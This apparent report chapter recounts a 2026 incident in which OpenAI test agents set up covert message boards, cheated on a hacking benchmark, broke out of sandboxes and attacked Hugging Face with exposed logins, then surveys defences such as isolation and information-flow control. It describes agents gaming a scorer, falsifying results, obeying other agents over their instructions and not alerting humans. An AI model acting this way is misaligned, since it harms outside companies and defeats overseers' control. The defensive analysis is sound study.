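The fresh copy of Artifactory erased all the old messages, but agents soon began exchanging new ones. The best evidence on what happened next comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The first agents in their data started running at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About 19 hours later, agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory again. That evening, an agent that did not know about the new channel started another, which became the main message board.

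Agents could still write to the service after the clean-up, though not in the same way. The basic access required for installing software also let them create folders, and a folder's name could hold a short message that other agents could read. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory's makers never designed it to keep users' activity separate. The agents also found several other places to write, both inside Artifactory and on outside websites, so blocking folder names alone would probably have moved the conversation to one of these.

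Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed, and erasing the messages also did not change that model. OpenAI believes this training made the model more likely to think of using Artifactory the same way again.

Many agents also had a strong reason to look for help. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task could not be solved, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

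The clean-up shows that deleting messages does little when agents can still write to the same service and have the same reasons to do so. It was not a fair test of whether closing a channel works, because the responders were not trying to close one. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It later removed Artifactory from these sandboxes as part of wider new isolation rules.

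### How the message board grew

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

The board grew quickly at first. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches.

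Unlike an agent worm, a message on the board needed no forwarding and could reach even agents that OpenAI launched later. This makes the reproduction number hard to apply. The number of agents that could read the service and the share of them stuck on a task limited growth.

Some agents took on leading roles. One with a large remaining budget inherited the notes of the agent that had started the board. When it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments that agents gave one another. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

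Most of this work was aimed at cheating on the test. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving their tasks. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those attempts.

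### From shared passwords to a shared attack

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal data. After a second agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

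By the afternoon of 11 July, agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code collections.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected.

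None of this reached a person. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that had thought about alerting humans and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so. An agent's refusal therefore limited its own actions but did not warn OpenAI about the other agents.

Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions starts on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July. The dates are consistent if the early actions were preparation. On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and they later used it as a base. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face as saying the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own systems. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, so the total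 overstates how much the agents did inside Hugging Face.

The accounts also differ on motive. According to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the test's solutions. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues instead conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The two motives overlap and the investigators did not check each case, but if most agents did want to understand the scorer, moving the solutions somewhere safer might not have prevented the attack.

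### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts, separating signs of real trouble from routine activity. Only the combination of several alerts revealed the attack.

The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys, along with others as a precaution. It also contacted Modal, which shut the agents out of the rented sandbox.

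The attack had already slowed by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all those the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think some outside process stopped the agents. Hugging Face's response therefore accounts for only part of the decline, and the attack might have gone much further if the coordinators had kept running.

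The agents did most of their damage over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen reliably before. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends. Nobody has shown that the timing affected OpenAI's response, but security teams, unlike AI agents, usually work at a slower pace on weekends.

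### What slowed the investigation

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

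Hugging Face does not state how much time it lost to the refusals. It advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model that they can run themselves. This also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the company.

The evidence was also unreliable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists invented log entries and repeated actions among the signs of an attack by AI agents. A co-author of the association's post-mortem writes on a page of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, that the agents unintentionally fabricated large amounts of evidence. The co-author recommends rebuilding machines from clean copies, since investigators might otherwise spend time reconstructing steps that never happened.

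Hugging Face also did not know whose agents had attacked it. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it could not name the model involved. It had no reason to call OpenAI, the only company that could stop the agents at their source.

### OpenAI connects the two investigations

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July.) OpenAI's agents were still active, and some had turned to OpenAI's own research systems after losing access to Hugging Face.

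At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a group of research machines.

Some of these agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator control of Artifactory by using keys and code that earlier agents had left in its storage.

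On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. The responders asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

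The stopping delay, from the return of the messages on 8 July to the first shutdowns on 19 July, was just over 11 days. The final alert came five and a half hours before those shutdowns. Responders had already identified the same kind of behaviour in an earlier test on 27 June, so the delay was not simply a failure of detection. If they had stopped that test and asked why its agents were communicating, OpenAI might not have launched the July tests in the same form. OpenAI has since set rules for when responders must pause a test.

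### What the independent investigators could see

The timeline of warnings and responses comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from 7 July or later. They did not examine the May messages, the events of 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response. Nobody outside the company has published a review of why the on-call staff let the June test continue.

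The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that any removal important to their conclusions is marked in the text.

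Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to review them. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

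Despite these limits, the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could compare the board with the transcripts. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that they had accounted for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Their explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain because it depends more on the AI model's interpretation.

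### A message board on a public wiki

Artifactory was one of at least two places where OpenAI's agents met. Outside researchers also linked the company's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face* describes these as a completely different set of agents, which took over a page to talk to one another. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after outsiders made them public.

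Far less information is available about the wiki than about Artifactory, so it is weak evidence of how often agents use public sites this way. It does show that a public wiki is much harder to control. OpenAI could search Artifactory's records, copy its contents and switch it off, but a public wiki belongs to someone else, and an agent that can edit web pages can choose from a very large number of them. Closing every internal channel would not have stopped the agents from using the wiki, although cutting off their internet access would have.

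### Isolation failure or collective behaviour

Security specialists disagree about how new the incident was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats it largely as an ordinary failure to separate systems and protect passwords. The attacker was unusually fast and acted on its own, but its methods were familiar. The remedies are familiar too: isolating any system that runs untrusted code, giving each program little access and making passwords expire quickly.

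The record suggests that carelessness explains much of the incident but not all of it. The agents created the first message board without hacking, using a shared login and a service they could write to. They entered Hugging Face with logins that people had left exposed. A sandbox with no shared service would have kept the agents apart, whatever they wanted to do. But the agents also found several flaws in Artifactory that its developer did not know about.

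Others regard the incident as something new. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case in which an autonomous system of AI agents designed and carried out such an attack. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

The strongest evidence for collective behaviour is that agents gave up their own chances to help others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treated it. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would tell the rest about the scorer. Other agents recruited these volunteers and sometimes pressured them. Good isolation would have prevented this, but the lack of it doesn't explain why agents with separate tasks behaved this way once they were in contact.

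The group was also less organised than the word "swarm" suggests. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none of them replied. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model they used for analysis may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

The behaviour also depended on the test conditions. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary commercial agents would form such a group.

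On balance, weak isolation made the incident possible, and cooperation between agents probably made it larger and faster. How much cooperation contributed is unknown, because one agent found both the exposed logins and the first way into Hugging Face, and it might have continued alone. To measure this, researchers would have to rerun the same agents without a message board. Only OpenAI could arrange that, because it holds the main model in restricted storage.

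## Limiting which agents and systems can reach one another

In July 2026, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages but left them places to write new ones. Removing the paths between agents is a more lasting remedy. It lowers the number of contacts in the formula for R, so it can end an outbreak even if every agent remains just as easy to fool. However, agents also use these paths for legitimate work, and a single overlooked path can undo much of the benefit.

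### Separate sandboxes

In the strictest design, each agent works in its own sandbox and cannot write to any place that another agent can read. The refund shop would delete its common notes file and send each agent only the details of the case it is handling. Agents could then no longer build a message board, and hostile text in one agent's memory would stay there. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of research on this approach, warns that reversing an attack is much harder once agents share memory.

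Giving up shared memory can make agents less useful. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave 42 ordinary browser tasks to groups of four GPT-4o agents that worked without a coordinator. The agents completed 97.6% of the tasks when they could see one another's full history, but 81.0% when each kept its memory private. With a coordinator, private memory did not lower the completion rate, probably because the coordinator passed on what the other agents needed.

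Separation fails when sandboxes share something their designers do not think of as storage, such as the folder names OpenAI's agents used for messages. An operator therefore has to check every place where an agent can leave information, including file names, error logs and job queues.

### Services that many agents use

Agents in separate sandboxes often need the same services, for example to download software. OpenAI had introduced Artifactory partly as a safety measure, because it let agents install software without contacting the public internet directly. But the agents shared one copy of Artifactory, which linked their sandboxes.

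An operator can also split a shared software store into several copies, each serving fewer agents. If 1,000 agents can write to one store, a message left there can reach 999 others. If 100 stores each serve ten agents, it can reach only nine, but the operator has to update and monitor 100 stores. A single store that agents can read but not write to is less work, although this works only if the software blocks writing through every kind of request.

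Copies have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one store will probably work on the rest. If the stores automatically exchange files, a hostile message can spread between them.

### Network access by approved list

An operator can list the addresses that an agent may contact and block all others. This would keep an agent from posting on a public wiki or attacking an outside company, even if it tried.

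A list of approved services fails when one of those services can reach places that are not on the list. Some of OpenAI's sandboxes could open web pages through a service with central controls. On 26 May, agents used that service to publish a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their requests to other websites. An operator therefore has to consider where each approved service can send data and whether it accepts uploads.

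Blocking access can also make a task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent searched for a solution for a long time and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to break into Artifactory. Before restricting access further, an operator should check that agents can still do their tasks and can stop and report when they cannot.

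### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

When many agents use one login, the operator can't tell from the login which of them acted, or cut off one agent without cutting off the rest. A separate identity for each agent solves both problems. It also lets a service show each agent only its own files, which would have blocked the first message board at OpenAI.

Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. At the Hugging Face attack's average rate of 163 actions per hour, a thief could take about 3,900 actions with a stolen credential that lasts a day, but about 41 with one that lasts 15 minutes. The AI agents that read Indian organisations' data in 2026 used the same exposed credentials in separate operations, so expiry would have helped those organisations too.

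If credentials are short-lived, the operator needs a service to issue and renew them for thousands of agents, and the agents stop working if it fails. The service is also an attractive target for attackers. In June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins to turn an ordinary login into an administrator's. Short lifetimes don't help if an attacker can keep renewing the credential.

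### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each agent has only the access its current task needs. The shop's reception agent could read orders but not send money, so a customer who hijacked it could not pay themselves directly. The customer could still make it send a false claim to the payments agent. Least privilege therefore limits the damage an agent can do directly more than the damage it can cause through other agents.

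Dividing access among agents can make a system easier to misuse. Hagag and colleagues gave 100 harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o. A single agent with all the tools completed 10 of them. When a coordinator divided the work among two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools, the system completed 38, 27 and 31 respectively. Each specialist received a harmless-looking step, such as filling in a field, and could not see its purpose. A coordinator with one assistant that had all the tools completed only 5, so delegation alone did not cause the increase.

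This problem may shrink with better models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful tasks in any arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. The experiment involved a malicious user but no hijacked agents. The coordinator could still have any action done by asking the right specialist, so the system as a whole had as much access as before. The results support checking the complete request before dividing it up, but they are not evidence against limiting each agent's access.

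### OpenAI's new isolation rules

OpenAI's August 2026 plan applies several of these measures to its research systems:

| Weakness in the earlier design | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents without direct internet access could reach it through other systems | Agents may contact only approved destinations, and OpenAI is limiting indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links |
| Some sandboxes for risky work had general web access | High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks |
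| Breaking through one barrier could open the way to others | Risky code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with separate network barriers around the sandbox and the wider group of machines |
| Shared services offered a way around the barriers | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing these services |
| A compromised system might change its own network rules | Separate gateways and firewalls enforce the rules |

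The events of 9 July show why OpenAI wanted more than one barrier. An agent broke out of the inner part of its sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but it then got out by attacking Artifactory, which had a connection the sandbox lacked. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, one compromised task should no longer be enough to open a route to the internet or internal networks.

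Two barriers help most when they fail independently. In that case, if an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each barrier, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both. But if one administrator account controls both barriers, an attacker who steals that account defeats both, so the second barrier adds little protection.

The new rules address the main paths that agents used in July, but OpenAI said much of the work was still in progress and gave no test results for the finished design. It plans to look for gaps by regularly having its own models attack the system. The response also slowed OpenAI's research. SecurityWeek reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, though concern about a new model's hacking ability contributed to these delays.

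### What CERT-In asked of developers

CERT-In's October advisory asked every organisation that builds or tests AI models to adopt similar protections, according to an article by B Ravindran and Jayat Joshi in The New Indian Express. It asked developers to isolate tests at the network level, so that the barrier does not depend on the agent's own machine, and to use imitation systems and logins that work only inside the test. It also asked that tests stop automatically if an agent touches a third party's system, and that developers notify victims and publish their safeguards.

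Synthetic targets reduce the harm from attacks that stay inside the test, but they do not prevent an agent from attacking systems outside it. OpenAI's agents had test programs to attack and still broke into a real company. Synthetic targets may also be simpler than real systems, which would make the test a poorer measure of what a model can do.

Ravindran and Joshi report another case, in which agents running on Tencent Cloud, apparently as part of a test, made more than 2,600 attempts to copy data from Alibaba's mapping service. An automatic stop that worked as CERT-In asks would have halted them after the first attempt. Third-party systems are hard to recognise, however, because ordinary software downloads also come from third parties, and an agent that goes through an internal service may appear never to have left the internal network. The stop works best with a list of approved addresses,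 because any attempt to contact an unlisted address can then trigger it.

These requests depend on developers setting up isolation correctly, which Anthropic and its testing partner failed to do. According to Ravindran and Joshi, a United Nations scientific panel concluded after the Hugging Face attack that organisations must verify isolation instead of assuming it. One way to verify it is to place a harmless program in the sandbox before each test and have it try to reach systems outside.

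### Ten agents in four layouts

Agents that work together need some connections, so an operator also has to choose how to arrange them. Consider ten agents in one of four layouts:

- In a chain, each agent sends its work to the next, and nothing travels back.
- In a hub, one coordinator exchanges messages with nine workers, who cannot contact one another.
- In a hierarchy, one agent at the top is connected to three managers, and each manager to two workers.
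- In a fully connected network, every agent can contact all the others.

Suppose a faulty agent sends a self-copying message once to each of its contacts. Each contact has a 50% chance of accepting it, and any that accept it send it once to each of their own contacts.

| Layout and position of the faulty agent | Direct contacts | Agents within reach over any number of hops | Average number of other agents affected |
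|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, first agent | 1 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Chain, last agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub, coordinator | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hub, worker | 1 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Hierarchy, top agent | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Hierarchy, worker | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Fully connected, any agent | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

For a worker in the hub, the average is 2.5, made up of 0.5 for the coordinator and 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 for the other workers. In the fully connected network, an agent that rejects the message from one contact will probably receive it again from others, so nearly every agent is affected.

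In the hub, the coordinator can protect the other agents. If it accepted only 10% of hostile messages, a faulty worker would affect 0.1 + 8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 others on average. Giving the same protection to one agent in the fully connected network would still leave more than eight affected. But the protection is useless if the attacker takes over the coordinator.

### Experiments with faulty and hostile agents

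Experiments have produced conflicting results about which layout is safest. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first comparisons in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They used teams of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, for programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, and made one agent in each team introduce mistakes. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of five agents that answered dangerous medical requests. One agent in each group was hostile and invented evidence to sway the others.

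More recent studies test other problems. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had one of six agents defend a wrong answer through ten rounds of discussion, and repeated this with six language models. Hagag and colleagues compared network layouts in the presence of a malicious user. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blocked, delayed or damaged messages between agents that otherwise worked properly.

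| Experiment | Measure | Results, from safest to least safe |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zhou and colleagues | Loss of performance | Hierarchy 5.5%, flat 10.5%, chain 23.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Fall in safety score | Decentralised 2.6%, layered 3.2%, hub 6.0%, shared pool 8.7% |
| Abedini and colleagues | Agents talked out of a correct answer | Hub with hostile worker 24%, fully connected 33%, hub with hostile coordinator 65% |
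| Hagag and colleagues, browser tasks | Harmful tasks completed by GPT-4o | Fully connected 7%, chain 16%, hub 31% |
| Hagag and colleagues, programming | Harmful tasks completed by GPT-4o | Hub 17.5%, fully connected 20.6%, chain 42.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tasks completed despite a fault | Flat 53.0%, chain 3.3%, hierarchy 3.2% |

### Why the findings conflict

How safe a hierarchy is depends largely on where the faulty agent sits. In both hierarchies that Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested, the faulty agent was at a lower level, and a sound agent above it could compare or criticise the answers. They did not test a faulty agent at the top, so their result does not show that hierarchies are safe in general.

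Based on the figures from Abedini and colleagues, if an attacker hijacks one of the six agents at random, the average success rate in the hub is (65% + 5 × 24%) / 6 ≈ 31%, almost the same as the 33% in the fully connected network. The hub is much worse only when the attacker can choose to hijack the coordinator. This may be possible even if the operator keeps the layout secret. *Illusion* (2026) warns that someone who obtains the agents' messages can try to work out who talks to whom and then target the most important agents.

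The kind of harm matters too. A worm needs to persuade each agent only once, so every extra link helps it. A wrong answer has to compete with other answers, and extra links also bring in honest ones. Abedini and colleagues describe this with a model in which each agent balances its own first opinion against the opinions of others. If an attacker never changes its mind and controls the coordinator, its share of the group's final opinion is

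1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

where N is the number of agents and ψ is the weight that honest agents give to others. With ten agents and ψ = 0.5, the share is 55%. According to their formulas for the other cases, it would be 19% in a fully connected network and 14% for a hostile worker in a hub, if agents listen equally to all their contacts. The fully connected network is therefore safer than a hub with a hostile coordinator in this model, although it was the worst layout for the worm.

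Hagag and colleagues attribute their results to what each agent could see. In the fully connected network, every agent knew the complete goal and could refuse it, while the specialists in the hub network saw only single steps. The ranking of the networks changed for programming tasks, perhaps because a chain of designer, programmer, reviewer and tester made a harmful request look like a normal specification.

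Researchers also use the same names for different layouts. The "flat" system that Zhou and colleagues tested was a chain with one extra link, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. Their "hierarchy" had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. The extra link helped when the fault affected the last transfer of evidence, but made almost no difference when the fault came earlier. The link would let a hostile message bypass the agent that checks the evidence, so a layout that tolerates lost messages well may be worse at stopping an attack.

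Chen and colleagues' comparison is somewhat uneven, because an AI evaluator scored the leader's verdict in the hub but the whole discussion in the decentralised group. Still, the gap between the two widened over time, and by the third round of discussion the hostile agent had lowered the hub's score by 17.2% and the decentralised group's by only 2% to 3%. The shared pool, where all agents read the same collection of messages, did worst in the first round, which supports removing shared writable state whichever layout an operator chooses.

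### How few links a network can manage with

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested whether fewer links lower R. They planted a false claim in one of six agents running on Grok 4.3 and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. One third of neighbours accepted the claim in every layout, so the increase came entirely from the additional contacts. However, the agents saw a reliability score for each source and always followed the source with the higher score. The experiment therefore confirms that R rises in proportion to the number of neighbours, but it does not show how easily Grok accepts false claims in normal use.

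Too few links make a group less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculate the trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and decide by majority vote among themselves and their neighbours. To be right 90% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If all agents have the same number of neighbours,

R = chance of accepting a false claim × exposures per link × number of neighbours

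where exposures per link is the average number of times an affected agent passes the claim to one neighbour. Suppose this number is 0.12. If agents accept one third of false claims, 16 neighbours give an R of 0.64, and the operator can go up to 24 before R reaches 1. If they accept two thirds, 16 neighbours already give an R of 1.28, so no layout is both accurate enough and safe from growing outbreaks.

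The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Agents that run on the same model often make the same mistakes, so they would need more neighbours to reach 90%, or might never reach it. The calculation also assumes that every extra link brings extra messages. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, adding links does not change the calculated R. An operator that cannot remove enough links without harming the agents' work has to limit the messages themselves or make agents less likely to act on them.

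## Limiting what a message can make an agent do

The reproduction number also falls when agents are less likely to act on the hostile messages they receive. An operator can lower that chance by training the model to refuse, or by adding ordinary software that blocks harmful actions whatever the model outputs. Chu traces every attack on agents' tools in the survey to misplaced trust in a source, and both approaches address that weakness.

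### Labels and fixed rules

Information-flow control labels data by its source and secrecy, and fixed rules outside the model then determine what an agent may do with it. Computer scientists developed the idea for conventional software in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapted it to AI agents.

Each piece of data gets two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines data, the software marks the result as untrusted if any source is untrusted, and lets only people who may read every source read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

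A language model complicates this because it processes text from several sources as one stream, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. The software usually can't tell which parts influenced the answer, so it gives the answer the combined labels of everything the model has read.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

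- **Trust rule:** an agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action or its details.
- **Secrecy rule:** an agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

### The wallet worm under these rules

Microsoft's relay worm carried instructions for each agent to fetch its principal's wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions. The software could label every message from another agent as untrusted and list the principal as the only permitted reader of the wallet data.

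| Step the worm asks for | Trust rule | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the wallet data | Allows it, if the operator counts reading as harmless | Allows it, because no data leaves |
| Send the data to the agent that asked | Refuses, because the request is untrusted | Refuses, because only the principal may read the data |
| Forward the instructions to another agent | Refuses, because the request is untrusted | Allows it, if the message contains no private data |

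The secrecy rule alone would stop the theft, but the worm could keep spreading and using up the agents' budgets. The trust rule also blocks the forwarding, so this worm's R would be 0 even if it fooled every model.

If a label travels with its message, rewording the message does not remove it. In Microsoft's test with an intermediary, the software would still have labelled the reworded questionnaire untrusted, because it was based on an untrusted message. Agreement among the three fake auditors would not have changed the label either, since combining untrusted messages produces an untrusted result.

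A strict trust rule would stop agents on such a platform from answering one another, because every reply is an action prompted by an untrusted message. An operator could instead allow replies to the sender but forbid messages to anyone else. Ordinary conversations could then continue, but the worm could not spread to a new agent.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Most useful agents have to read untrusted text, and once a model has read some, the trust rule blocks it from taking consequential actions for the rest of the task. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to get around this. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools, but only a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as systems that use this pattern.

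Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the refund shop's head of operations asks a CaMeL agent for an email that summarises the day's complaints:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and emails the summary to the head of operations.
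2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the complaints in a variable, a named container that the privileged model can refer to but not open.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which goes into a second variable.
4. The software records that the summary came from the complaints.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks whether the recipient may receive data from the complaints.

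A hostile complaint can make the summary wrong. If the program contains a choice between two steps, the complaint can also influence which one runs. But it can't add a payment or another recipient, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the complaint.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL had a comparatively modest loss of usefulness and was much more secure than three simpler defences: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

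### What FIDES stops and what it costs

Costa and colleagues' FIDES lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. It hides data in a variable only when reading the data would add a stricter label. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A hostile email might produce a false "yes", but that answer can't carry a worm's instructions.

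Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, using their corrected counts of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
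| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the rules, so hiding data recovered only a small part of the loss. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES beat the basic agent by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 8 with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle variables better.

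A better model can't recover all the lost tasks. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to read data before it knows what to do next. Some banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside. The rules block this deliberately, because a prompt injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in the data it reads.

The zero in the table means that no attack broke the rules, but some could still influence what the agent wrote. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection because, for example, the rules had blocked the action or the attack had changed only some text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a real operator has to choose labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

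The rules also do not cover everything an agent reveals. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where content from a source reappears in the output, from implicit influence, where the source only affects a decision. If an agent emails a supplier only when its principal's balance is above £10,000, the email reveals something about the balance without mentioning it. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to stop them would block too much ordinary work.

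### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

An agent with a limited job may not need a full labelling system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

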